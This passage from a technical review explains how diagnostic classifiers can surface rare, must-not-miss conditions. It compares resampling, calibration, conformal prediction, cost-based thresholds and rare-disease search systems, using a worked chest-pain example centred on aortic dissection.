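The formula assumes that patients with a given condition have the same mix of findings in both populations. Copying or removing patients at random roughly preserves that mix, but SMOTE changes it by inventing new combinations of findings. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested a two-outcome version of the formula on models trained with SMOTE. It measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency when cases are grouped by predicted probability. The formula left this error almost unchanged, at 0.096 compared with 0.090. Liu attributes the failure to the invented cases but has not proved this.

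Recalibration works without the assumption. It uses cases held back from training to fit a curve that converts the classifier's probabilities into observed frequencies. In Liu's test, this reduced the error to 0.026. For rare conditions, though, the held-back data may be too sparse to fit the curve well, for example if only two of 1,000 held-back patients have a dissection.

### What happens on clinical data

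Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *Tipping the Balance*. They used eight types of model and ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Each task had two outcomes, such as death or survival, and the rarer outcome made up 1.9% to 34.9% of cases. They trained each model on the original data, then on data in which they had made the two outcomes equally common by copying cases, removing cases or using SMOTE. They tested every version on patients with the outcomes in their original proportions.

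None of the methods consistently improved AUROC, which typically changed by −0.002 with copying, −0.004 with removal and −0.01 with SMOTE. The predicted probabilities became much less accurate. One of the datasets covered 4,407 people with new chest pain, of whom 11.1% had significantly narrowed coronary arteries. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

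| Training data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.089 |
| Copying | 0.76 | 0.201 |
| Removal | 0.75 | 0.212 |
| SMOTE | 0.76 | 0.198 |

A program that gave every patient a probability of 11.1% would have a Brier score of 0.099. All three resampled models scored worse than this, so a doctor who took their probabilities literally would be better off with no model. Most of the error from copying was predictable, because the model overestimated the logarithm of the odds by 2.08, which is the natural logarithm of 88.9 ÷ 11.1, the factor by which resampling had changed the odds. The restoring formula should remove most of this error.

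Removal did improve separation in one dataset, on low blood sugar in intensive care, where AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and changing the decision threshold to find more of the rare cases. They tested only equal proportions, so milder resampling might do less harm, and they did not examine recalibration thoroughly.

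Liu is less critical of SMOTE. On five public datasets, only one of them medical, SMOTE raised the calibration error of two types of tree-based model from 0.052 to 0.061 on average and improved AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867. Liu concludes that the better AUROC usually justifies the worse calibration. After the recalibration that Liu also recommends, however, AUROC fell to between 0.846 and 0.848, slightly below the original 0.850. Part of this drop came from holding back data for recalibration, but a developer who needs well-calibrated probabilities would have gained nothing from SMOTE in these tests.

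Removing common cases did far more damage, raising the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because another balanced sample of that size did equally badly. But both samples were small and balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of equal proportions.

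The review by Intharah and colleagues, which compared SMOTE with no resampling across many combinations of dataset and model, helps explain why SMOTE remains popular. SMOTE gave a higher G-mean, which combines the recall of the two groups at a fixed cut-off, in 83.5% of the combinations, but a higher AUROC in only 49.7%. It mostly made models predict the rare outcome more often without making them better at recognising it. For two strong types of model, changing the cut-off gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE without altering the predicted probabilities. SMOTE does seem to help weaker models. In an older comparison across 104 datasets, cited in the review, it raised the average AUROC of one such model from 0.857 to 0.900.

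### From two outcomes to hundreds of conditions

All of this clinical evidence comes from tasks with two outcomes, while a symptom classifier may have hundreds of conditions. The same formula describes the effect on the probabilities for any number of conditions, so the effect still occurs with hundreds and may be even worse. Suppose a classifier covers 10 common conditions that account for 97% of patients and 490 rare ones that share the other 3%. In a training set with equal numbers of cases for each condition, the rare conditions would make up 98% of the cases. A patient with vague symptoms would then almost certainly see a rare condition at the top of the list. Logit adjustment with τ = 1 would produce the same ranking, which is a good reason to start with a much smaller value.

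The evidence on separation is less certain to carry over to classifiers with many conditions. When there are only two outcomes, changing the priors shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. This doesn't affect AUROC, so any change in AUROC must come from what the model learned. With hundreds of conditions, the size of the shift depends on which other conditions are plausible for the patient, so a single cut-off cannot reproduce the shift.

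Few studies have tested resampling with more than two outcomes. Of the 37 variants of SMOTE that Intharah and colleagues examined, only 13 had been tested with three or more outcomes. One benchmark, *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (2026), found resampling more competitive in such tasks, and SMOTE had the highest F1 of the methods tested. But XGBoost, a standard tree-based model, came close without any correction, and the rankings did not account for calibration.

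The image studies cover hundreds or thousands of classes and support logit adjustment more clearly, but most of them test on equal numbers of images per class, which makes ordinary accuracy the same as balanced accuracy. In a clinic, most patients have common conditions, so the same adjustment would cause more errors than those results suggest.

### One score for the order, another for the reader

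Developers can avoid much of this trouble by using an adjusted score to order the list while still showing the ordinary calibrated posterior as the percentage next to each condition. At τ = 0.3, the list for a patient with tearing pain would show dissection first at 11.2% and muscle strain below it at 56.1%. The list would need a heading such as "consider first", since readers normally expect the highest percentage at the top.

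Converting the adjusted scores to percentages would be a mistake. Dissection would get 37% at τ = 0.3 and 94.5% at τ = 1, but 11% of these patients have one. A doctor might reasonably order a scan at 11% and call a surgeon at 94.5%.

Even a calibrated posterior is correct only for patients like those in the training data. The formula that restores the real priors can also adapt a classifier to a new clinic, age group or region, using the priors for that setting. Suppose 1% of chest-pain patients in an emergency department have a dissection, and the other three conditions keep their relative proportions. The probability of dissection given tearing pain then rises from 11.2% to 38.9%. In a student clinic where 1 in 10,000 chest-pain patients has a dissection, the probability is 0.6%.

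Cui and colleagues use a similar correction to make their generator imitate another hospital's patients without retraining it. The correction again assumes that each condition causes the same symptoms equally often in both places, which can easily be false when the patients' ages differ. If only 30% of the emergency department's older patients with a dissection reported tearing pain, instead of 60%, the correct probability of dissection would be 24%, not 38.9%. The developer would then need data on how symptoms differ with age, as well as new priors.

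A clinic can estimate the new priors by counting its confirmed diagnoses, but the yearly count may be very small for a condition that affects one patient in 500, and missed cases would make it too low. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that logit adjustment can handle a known change in the priors but not one that is unknown or still under way. During an outbreak, for example, last year's priors would make the score too low for the condition that doctors most need to see on the list.

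## Setting a separate listing threshold for each condition

A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and set a separate listing threshold for each condition. The classifier then lists condition d when its probability reaches its threshold, t_d. The threshold could be 1% for aortic dissection and 20% for muscle strain. Lowering the threshold for dissection puts it on more lists without removing any other condition, whereas logit adjustment can reorder the whole list.

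Choosing the thresholds is difficult because a classifier with 164 conditions needs 164 of them. Developers can use past cases to set each threshold so that the list would have included the condition for most patients who had it. They can also base the threshold on how much worse it is to omit the condition than to list it needlessly.

### Thresholds from past cases

Conformal prediction is a way of setting thresholds so that the lists reach a chosen coverage, meaning the share of patients whose true condition is listed. For a target of 90%, the basic version works as follows:

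1. Set aside n patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the classifier did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each of them, note the probability that the classifier gave to the patient's true condition.
3. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and go down to position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
4. Use the probability at that position as the threshold for every condition.

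With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th highest probability. If the next patient comes from the same population, the probability of that patient's true condition is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99. It reaches the threshold if it ranks in the top 90, so the list includes the true condition 90% of the time.

This argument holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate. In tests on retinal diseases, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared lists built from a model's raw probabilities with lists built by conformal prediction, using a 90% coverage target for both. The raw lists covered at most 37% of cases, while the conformal lists covered between 86% and 95%.

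### How 90% overall can mean 0% for a rare condition

Overall coverage, like top-k accuracy, weights each condition by its prior, so leaving dissection off every list lowers coverage by only 0.2 percentage points. A 90% target allows the true condition to be missing from the list for 10% of patients, 50 times as many as have a dissection.

Suppose the developer calibrates on another 10,000 chest-pain patients with the same mix of conditions, and tearing pain is again the only question. The threshold is the 9,001st highest probability. The first 9,000 patients are all those with strain or reflux, plus the 20 coronary patients with tearing pain. The next patient has a dissection with tearing pain and a probability of 11.2%, which becomes the threshold. This threshold lists dissection for the 12 patients who have it with tearing pain, but omits coronary disease for 980 of the 1,000 people who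 have it. With a target of 89%, the threshold would be 30%. Neither coronary disease nor dissection would appear on any list, yet the lists would cover 89.7% of patients.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, describe a hypothetical program for head scans with the same flaw. Its lists contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but they name only common and fairly harmless findings such as concussion, never a bleed inside the skull. In the researchers' tests on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the lists included the right label 89.8% of the time overall, almost exactly the target, but 99.2% of the time for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

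Medical images show the same pattern. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) applied the method to photographs of seven skin conditions, using 500 calibration images. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage exceeded it for ordinary moles, the most frequent condition, and fell short for the other six, including melanoma. A clinic would want higher coverage for melanoma than for moles, since omitting a melanoma does far more harm.

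The overall guarantee also depends on the mix of conditions staying the same. When Mehrtens and colleagues changed the mix in a set of tissue images, coverage no longer matched the target. The chest-pain lists built for 90% coverage would have lower coverage in a heart clinic, where more of the patients have the coronary disease that those lists usually omit.

### A guarantee for each condition

The direct fix is to run the procedure separately for each condition, using only the calibration patients who have it. Each condition then has its own threshold and its own 90% guarantee. These guarantees still hold if the conditions become more or less common, as long as each condition still causes the same symptoms at the same rates.

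Dissection has 20 calibration cases, and its threshold is the 19th highest probability among them. Twelve of the 20 have a probability of 11.2% and eight have 0.08%. The threshold is therefore 0.08%, and the program lists dissection for all 10,000 patients.

The threshold for strain is 60%, the probability of strain in patients without tearing pain. Patients with tearing pain have a 56% probability of strain, so strain disappears from their lists even though it is their most likely condition. Reflux disappears too, leaving only coronary disease and dissection, although 75 of these 107 patients have strain or reflux. All four conditions still meet the target because hardly anyone with strain or reflux has tearing pain. Guaranteeing coverage for every condition therefore doesn't guarantee it for every kind of patient. Ding and colleagues note that no method can promise coverage for every possible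 set of findings without further assumptions about the data.

Separate thresholds also require enough cases. With eight, the procedure calls for position 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to the ninth highest probability, which does not exist. The threshold then has to be zero, and the condition appears on every list. The minimum number of cases is

1 ÷ (1 − target coverage) − 1

which is 9 for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Nine dissections take about 4,500 chest-pain patients to collect.

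Even nine or ten cases give an unreliable threshold. With ten, the threshold is the lowest of the ten probabilities. If all ten cases come from the 80% of dissection patients to whom the classifier gives the highest probabilities, the threshold will be too high and coverage will fall below 80%. The chance of that is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, found such a spread when they repeatedly calibrated a classifier of colon tissue images, aiming for 90% overall coverage. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, and the problem disappeared only at 200 images. The guarantee still held, because it applies to the average over many calibrations. But a hospital that calibrates once and uses the program for years depends on the coverage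 of that one calibration, and Kladny and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will give clinicians false confidence.

### Shorter lists with weaker guarantees

Pooling conditions is one way to cope with scarce cases. Ding and colleagues (2023) group conditions with similar calibration probabilities and set one threshold per group. A condition with too few cases to be placed in a group gets the overall threshold, so pooling does not help the rarest conditions.

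Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, look for a middle course when many conditions have few cases or none. One of their methods keeps a single threshold but applies it to a different score:

p(y|x) ÷ p(y)

The score divides p(y|x), the posterior of condition y given the findings x, by the condition's prior p(y), as logit adjustment does at full strength. If the probabilities are correct, then provably no other lists of the same average length have higher macro-coverage, which is the average of the coverage for each condition. The developer still sets the threshold by the basic procedure, so the lists keep their overall 90% guarantee.

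The method sets each condition's threshold in proportion to its prior. For the chest-pain patients, the cut-off for the ratio is 0.99, so strain is listed at a probability of 59% or higher and dissection at 0.2% or higher.

Their other method takes a weighted average of the overall threshold and the condition's own:

t_d = w × (separate threshold for d) + (1 − w) × (overall threshold)

A condition with too few cases gets a separate threshold of zero before averaging. Guaranteed overall coverage drops from 90% to 80%, although coverage in tests stayed close to 90% or above. With w = 0.9, the threshold for dissection is 1.2%, the weighted average of 0.08% and 11.2%.

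| Method, with a 90% target | List with tearing pain | List without tearing pain | Coverage of coronary disease | Coverage of dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall threshold | All four | Strain, reflux | 2% | 60% |
| Separate thresholds | Coronary, dissection | All four | 100% | 100% |
| Posterior ÷ prior | Dissection, coronary | Strain, reflux, coronary | 100% | 60% |
| Averaged thresholds, w = 0.9 | Strain, coronary, dissection | Strain, reflux | 2% | 60% |

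One question divides patients into only two groups, so a tiny change in a threshold can add a condition to nearly 10,000 lists or remove it from them. A real classifier produces many more distinct probabilities, so its lists change more gradually.

Ding and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of 1,081 plant species and on a wildlife collection with 8,142 species. All the methods in the table reached overall coverage of about 90% or more.

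| Method | Plants: macro-coverage | Plants: species covered at most half the time | Plants: average list | Wildlife: macro-coverage | Wildlife: average list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall threshold | 52.5% | 38.9% | 1.6 | 84.9% | 10.9 |
| Separate thresholds | 97.6% | 0% | 780 | 99.2% | 7,430 |
| Posterior ÷ prior | 75.5% | 16.7% | 2.6 | 87.5% | 11.3 |
| Averaged thresholds, w = 0.9 | 67.1% | 24.8% | 2.2 | 89.1% | 16.8 |
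| Averaged thresholds, w close to 1 | 85.6% | 9.8% | 7.6 | 94.7% | 55.8 |

Separate thresholds were useless here because most species had too few calibration images and so appeared on every list. Dividing by the prior added one name to the average plant list and more than halved the number of species that the lists usually missed. Averaging with w close to 1 improved coverage further and kept the plant lists under eight names. That length is reasonable for a clinician, but a list of 56 names, as in the wildlife test, would be too long.

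None of this helps if the classifier has not learned to recognise the species. The endangered shrub *Abeliophyllum distichum* had only four images, and in the tests neither the overall threshold nor the divided score put it on a list when it was the right answer.

Dividing by the prior favours whatever is rare, including rare conditions that are harmless. Ding and colleagues therefore also give a weighted form:

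ω(y) × p(y|x) ÷ p(y)

The developer chooses the weight ω(y) according to how much each condition matters. In a plant identification experiment, 33 threatened species received up to 1,000 times the weight of the others. Coverage of the threatened species rose, the lists grew slightly, and coverage of the other species did not noticeably change. A medical developer could give more weight to must-not-miss conditions. In the chest-pain example, however, weighting dissection only about 2.5 times as heavily as the other conditions would be enough to put it on all 10,000 lists.

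Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, instead make it harder for common conditions to enter a list when they rank low for a particular case. On one version of ImageNet, this cut the difference in coverage between common and rare classes from 2.18 to 1.11 percentage points and shortened the average list from 36.4 names to 34.0. However, the method still guarantees only overall coverage.

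### Guaranteeing the average over conditions

Dividing by the prior aims for high macro-coverage but does not guarantee any particular level. In *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) provide a guarantee by giving each condition the same total weight in the calibration data, shared among its cases. The developer then goes down the sorted probabilities until the accumulated weight, rather than the number of patients, reaches the target.

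A small correction makes the guarantee exact. The developer raises the target by the largest value, over all conditions with calibration cases, of

weight of the condition ÷ number of its calibration cases

With four equally weighted conditions and 20 dissection cases, the correction is 0.25 ÷ 20, or 1.25 percentage points, so guaranteeing 90% macro-coverage requires a target of 91.25%. In the chest-pain example, listing strain, reflux and coronary disease for everyone, and dissection only for patients with tearing pain, gives macro-coverage of exactly 90%. To reach 91.25%, the program has to list all four conditions for everyone. With only two dissection cases, the correction would be 12.5 points and the target would exceed 100%.

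The correction matters less with many conditions, because each one carries little weight. On 857 wildlife species, the method achieved macro-coverage of 90.1% with an average list of 7.5 names, compared with 206 for separate thresholds. On 330 plant species with a 95% target, its lists averaged 4.4 names, compared with 263. These tests left out species with too few images to measure coverage reliably. Conditions without calibration cases count as missed, and if they carry more than 10% of the weight at a 90% target, the program lists every condition. Bhattacharyya and colleagues allow the developer to lower the weights of such conditions after counting the cases, which shortens the lists by giving less priority to the conditions with the least data.

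Like other averages over conditions, macro-coverage can be high even when some conditions are never listed. A classifier with 164 conditions could omit 16 of them from every list, cover the other 148 perfectly and still reach 90.2%.

### A test on parkinsonian conditions

The closest clinical test of separate thresholds concerns Parkinson's disease and the rarer disorders that resemble it. Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, used the records of 3,434 people in a Canadian research network. Of these, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 410 were healthy and 171 belonged to an "atypical" group, which combined several related disorders. A typical person's record was missing about three-quarters of its entries.

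When the program reported just its top choice, it was right for 89.3% of test records but for only 10.3% of people in the atypical group. Bi and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each group, with a coverage target of 95% for the atypical group and 90% for each of the other two. Using the same probabilities, the program now listed the atypical group for 98.1% of the people in it, and the average list had 1.85 of the three possible entries.

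The study also shows that a high coverage figure can mean little. Bi and colleagues allowed for the missing entries by building lists under 21 sets of assumptions and combining them. The combined lists included the atypical group for every person in it, but also for about 97% of everyone else. Of the people whose list named the atypical group, 5.1% belonged to it, barely more than its 5.0% share of all the records, so its presence on a list was almost uninformative.

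A more selective version added labels to shorter lists according to a table of costs. It listed the atypical group for 97.3% of the people in that group and on 77% of all lists, so it narrowed the possibilities for some people. It also put Parkinson's disease on every list, so its 100% coverage of that disease was automatic. A report of coverage for a rare condition needs to state how often the program lists the condition for people who do not have it.

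Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they developed and tested the methods on the same group of people, that 171 atypical participants were too few to measure coverage for each atypical disorder, and that they did not examine whether clinicians could use the lists.

### Thresholds from consequences

A coverage target of 90% treats omitting a mole and omitting a melanoma as equally acceptable. The alternative is to base each condition's threshold on the consequences for the patient. Pauker and Kassirer introduced this approach to medicine in 1975 to decide when a disease is probable enough to treat, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*

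*The threshold model revisited* sets out their reasoning with four outcomes, each with a value called a utility. Applied to listing, U1 is the utility of listing a condition that the patient has, U2 of listing one that the patient does not have, U3 of omitting one that the patient has, and U4 of omitting one that the patient does not have. If the condition has probability p, then:

expected utility of listing = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

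expected utility of omitting = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

The benefit of a needed listing is B = U1 − U3, and the cost of a needless one is C = U4 − U2. Subtracting one line from the other shows that listing is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. The two sides are equal at

t = C ÷ (C + B)

If a needed listing does 99 times as much good as a needless one does harm, then B = 99C and the threshold is 1%. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to a life or to a doctor's time.

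For chest pain, a 1% threshold lists dissection for the 107 patients with tearing pain. There are about eight incorrect listings for each correct one, and the threshold still misses the eight patients who have a dissection without tearing pain.

| Benefit of a needed listing ÷ cost of a needless one | Threshold | Patients with dissection on their list | Dissections listed | Needless listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
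| 4 | 20% | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| 99 | 1% | 107 | 12 of 20 | 95 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 107 | 12 of 20 | 95 |
| 1,999 | 0.05% | 10,000 | 20 of 20 | 9,980 |

Any ratio from about 8 to about 1,235 gives the same lists, so two doctors whose estimates of the harm of a missed dissection differ a hundredfold could still agree on the program. Above that range, the program lists dissection for everyone, which catches the last eight patients but adds 9,893 listings, or about 1,237 for each of those patients.

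A lower threshold cannot separate those eight from the other patients without tearing pain, but another finding might. Suppose a nurse measures blood pressure in both arms of every patient without tearing pain. Using the invented frequencies from earlier, about 299 would show a large difference, and two or three of those would have a dissection, a probability of 0.8%. A threshold of 0.5% would then add 299 listings instead of 9,893. This approach would still miss five or six dissections and require nearly 10,000 extra pairs of readings.

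### Checking whether a threshold is worth using

Decision curve analysis uses the same ratio to judge whole programs. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The method counts correct results and subtracts false alarms at the rate that the threshold implies:

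net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At a 1% threshold, each false alarm cancels out 1/99 of a correct listing. Listing dissection for patients with tearing pain produces 12 correct listings and 95 false alarms per 10,000 patients, so its net benefit is about 11 correct listings. The net benefit is −81 if dissection is listed for everyone and zero if it is never listed.

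A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the horizontal axis "preference", because the threshold reflects how someone weighs missed cases against false alarms. Published ranges are often unsuitable for must-not-miss conditions. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, for example, covers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending patients directly to an invasive heart examination. At 5%, a missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms. For dissection, developers would need to examine thresholds well below 1%.

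Separate thresholds require accurate probabilities, unlike conformal prediction. A classifier trained on equal numbers of the four conditions would give dissection a probability of 12% even without tearing pain, so the developer would have to restore the real priors before using a 1% threshold. Such low probabilities are also hard to check, because confirming that a stated 1% is correct takes hundreds of patients with that probability.

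Developers can combine the two approaches by setting the thresholds from consequences and then measuring coverage on past cases. They can also use the formula to check an existing threshold, because a threshold of t implies that a needed listing is worth (1 − t) ÷ t needless ones. Separate 90% guarantees produced a threshold of 0.08% for dissection, which implies a ratio of about 1,235, and 60% for strain, which implies that a needed listing is worth less than a needless one. Nobody chose these ratios, and a doctor asked about them might well reject them.

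### Who sets the costs

The formula doesn't specify whose harms and benefits to count. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* points out that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. A patient who fears a missed dissection may want it listed at a probability of 0.1%, while the head of a crowded emergency department has to consider the people who wait longer when others are scanned. If the developer fixes the threshold in the program, neither of them can change it.

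Doctors already weigh these trade-offs informally. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how they may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. A developer could show a group of clinicians the table of consequences, ask how many needless listings they would accept to catch one more dissection, and publish the answer with the program. Bi and colleagues set the penalties for errors themselves and describe them as choices made for the study, with no evidence that they reflect clinical value.

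The threshold also depends on what the reader will do next. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) distinguishes the probability at which testing becomes worthwhile from a higher one at which treatment should begin without further tests. Listing a condition makes even less work for the doctor than ordering a test, because one more question may be enough to dismiss it. The listing threshold should therefore be no higher than the testing threshold, and for aortic dissection it could be much lower than the probability at which anyone would order a scan. A needless listing does more harm in an online symptom checker, because a member of the public who reads "aortic dissection" cannot check for it and may go straight to hospital. But listing the condition may also be more useful there, because the reader is less likely than a doctor to have thought of it already.

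Needless listings also add up across conditions, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose a program covers 50 dangerous conditions, each of which causes 95 needless listings per 10,000 patients, as dissection does. Each threshold is reasonable by itself, but together they produce 4,750 needless listings, almost one for every two patients. The tenth alarming name on a list probably gets less attention than the first, so adding it helps less. A developer who sets the thresholds one at a time should check the length of the complete lists and, if they are too long, raise the thresholds where a missed condition does the least harm.

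### Fixed lists and split displays

Clinicians may decide that some conditions should be listed however low their probability, which amounts to a threshold of zero. The program can then show a fixed must-not-miss list for each complaint. For chest pain, it might always name aortic dissection, heart attack and a blood clot in the lungs.

A fixed list needs no probabilities or calibration cases, and it can include conditions that are missing from the classifier's label set. However, it isn't tailored to the individual patient. Doctors who see the same three names for every chest pain will probably stop reading them, much as they would with the combined lists in the parkinsonian study. The list is more useful if each name appears with a question or examination that would make the condition more or less likely. For dissection, for example, the program could prompt the doctor to check whether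 the pain was sudden and tearing and whether blood pressure differs between the arms. The findings then go into the classifier, and dissection moves from the fixed list to the differential if its probability passes 1%.

The program also has to show why it lists each condition. In a single list, a dissection with a 1% probability looks unimportant if it is at the bottom and looks like the most likely diagnosis if it is at the top. Showing the most probable conditions in one panel and the rare or dangerous ones in another avoids both problems. DXplain has long shown common and rare diseases separately, and Isabel, a commercial diagnostic program for doctors, flags diagnoses that should not be missed.

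A panel for rare conditions would list different diseases from a panel for dangerous ones. Coronary disease is common and dangerous, so it would appear only in the panel for dangerous conditions, while a rare, harmless rash would appear only in the panel for rare ones. The panel for dangerous conditions is more useful to someone deciding whom to send home. A specialist looking for the cause of a long-standing illness may prefer the panel for rare conditions.

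A separate panel may also improve later versions of the classifier. Ding and colleagues describe how, when a rare plant species looks like a common one, users can end up seeing only the common name and confirming it. Their confirmations become training data, and the rare species becomes even rarer in the records. A hospital that retrains its classifier on diagnoses doctors chose from its lists runs the same risk unless those lists include the rare condition.

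## Adding a second system that searches for rare conditions

Thresholds for listing a condition cannot help if the condition is missing from the label set or the classifier never learned to recognise it. A developer can instead let the classifier handle common conditions and add a second system that uses other knowledge to search for rare ones. A merging step then selects which suggestions from the two systems to show.

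Suppose two of the eight dissection patients without tearing pain mention that they have Marfan syndrome, the inherited disorder that can weaken the aorta. A classifier can learn little from two patients, but medical textbooks link Marfan syndrome to dissection, and a program built on that knowledge could suggest dissection for both. If three patients with other causes of chest pain also have the syndrome, two of the program's five suggestions are correct. Neither system can distinguish the other six dissection patients from patients with other conditions.

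The merging step is harder to design. If it always adds the second system's best suggestion, all 10,000 patients get a rare condition on their list. If it adds only suggestions that score above a cut-off, the scores have to separate good suggestions from bad ones. A language model can also choose from the two lists, but then nobody knows in advance how probable a rare condition must be to appear.

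### Training a model to suggest rare diseases

Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, built a system of this kind called RareScale. It works in five steps:

1. An expert system descended from Internist-1 and QMR invents patients. For each disease, medical experts have rated from 1 to 5 how often each finding occurs and how strongly it suggests the disease. The program picks a rare disease, then draws the patient's age and sex, risk factors and symptoms, starting with the most frequent.
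2. The expert system produces a differential of up to five rare diseases for each invented patient. The researchers keep the patient only if the intended disease comes first.
3. A language model turns the findings into a conversation between the patient and a clinician.
4. A small language model, the candidate generator, learns to produce the expert system's list from the conversation alone.
5. For a new conversation, a larger language model writes five diagnoses of its own, reads the generator's suggestions, and picks a final five from both lists. It can reject all the rare suggestions.

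The researchers tested the system on 3,403 simulated conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the larger model.

| Source of the rare suggestions | Right disease first | Right disease in the final five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o itself | 26.0% | 52.7% |
| Trained candidate generator | 33.1% | 74.4% |

The gain came from the expert system's knowledge, which the generator had learned, rather than from a reminder to think of rare diseases. Asking GPT-4o to suggest rare diseases itself made the results slightly worse.

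The merging step lost part of that gain. The generator's own list included the right disease for 88.8% of the patients, so GPT-4o dropped the right disease for at least 14% of them. Dropping rare suggestions is often sensible in a clinic, where most people have something common. But every test patient had one of 575 rare diseases, so the test could not show whether GPT-4o drops the suggestions it should, or how often a patient with a cold would see a rare disease on the list.

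The test was also easier than real practice, because the same expert system generated the training and test patients. As with DDXPlus, the filter in the second step removed patients whose disease was hard to recognise. It also removed 55 diseases, including Friedreich's ataxia, a disorder of the nervous system, because fewer than 50 of 200 attempts for each produced a usable patient.

The generator was also sensitive to wording. When it was trained only on conversations written by GPT-4o, its list included the right disease for 88.0% of new GPT-4o conversations but only 44.2% of those written by Anthropic's Claude. Training on both kinds raised the figure for Claude's conversations to 77.8%. The two models probably write more like each other than like real patients.

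Schumacher and colleagues suggest that a clinic could hold back the rare suggestions until treatment for a common condition has failed. Their example is legionellosis, a lung infection that resembles flu or ordinary pneumonia. Waiting would spare many patients needless alarm, but it would be far too slow for a dissection.

### A scanner with weak confidence scores

RareScale needs a large set of expert ratings and a training run. A second system that takes less work to build can search a database of rare diseases for descriptions that resemble the patient's. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes a diagnostic program that combines this kind of search with a language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The program is meant for clinics without specialists or a reliable internet connection.

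Singh tested the combination on 750 published case reports of unusual illnesses. Of these, 500 were a random sample, and the other 250 had diagnoses listed under exactly the same name in the program's disease databases.

| Right diagnosis found by | Random sample | Exact-name group |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, first five | 75.2% | 73.6% |
| Scanner, anywhere on its list | 23.6% | 35.6% |
| Scanner only | 3.2% | 6.8% |
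| Either system | 78.4% | 80.4% |

Most of the scanner's correct suggestions were therefore already on the language model's list. The scanner added a correct suggestion for 16 patients in the random sample and 17 in the other group. Even these figures may be too high, because a suggestion counted as correct if software judged its name similar enough in meaning to the true diagnosis. When Singh required identical names, the language model's result fell from 75.2% to 6.6%. That standard is too strict, since one disease can have several names, but the drop is large enough that many of the suggestions counted as correct could have been related diseases.

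The scanner's confidence scores could not solve the merging problem. On average, they were only about 0.06 higher when the scanner was right than when it missed. Suggestions that shared no word with the true diagnosis had an average confidence of about 0.64. Any cut-off that removed most of the wrong suggestions would probably remove most of the right ones too. Singh leaves the scanner off by default and intends it for patients with at least eight symptoms, which would exclude a patient whose only symptom is a sudden tearing pain.

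Errors in reading the patient's answers can also mislead a search. In 26 cases, the program turned a symptom the patient did not have into evidence of disease. It read "denied pain" as insensitivity to pain, which is a sign of some rare disorders. Such errors matter more in a search for rare diseases than in a general classifier because the search relies heavily on unusual findings.

### Matching findings to disease profiles

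Phenotype rankers are programs that order diseases by how well a patient's findings match curated disease profiles. They usually describe findings with the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of about 18,000 abnormalities arranged from general to specific. "Absence seizure", for example, is listed under "seizure", so a patient with absence seizures can match a disease whose profile lists only seizures.

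A good ranker gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. Jiang and colleagues built one that uses a measure called information content:

information content of a finding = −log(share of disease profiles that include it)

Their ranker covers 8,553 disease profiles. With natural logarithms, a finding that appears in 2,000 of them has a weight of about 1.5, and one that appears in only five has a weight of about 7.4.

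The formula counts diseases, not patients, so a disease's prior has no influence. Suppose a ranker has profiles for the four chest-pain conditions, and only the dissection profile includes sudden tearing pain. Chest pain is in all four profiles, so it gets a weight of zero. Sudden tearing pain gets a weight of 1.4, and the ranker puts dissection first for all 107 patients who report it, although 95 of them have something else. Logit adjustment at full strength gave the same result because it also removes the prior.

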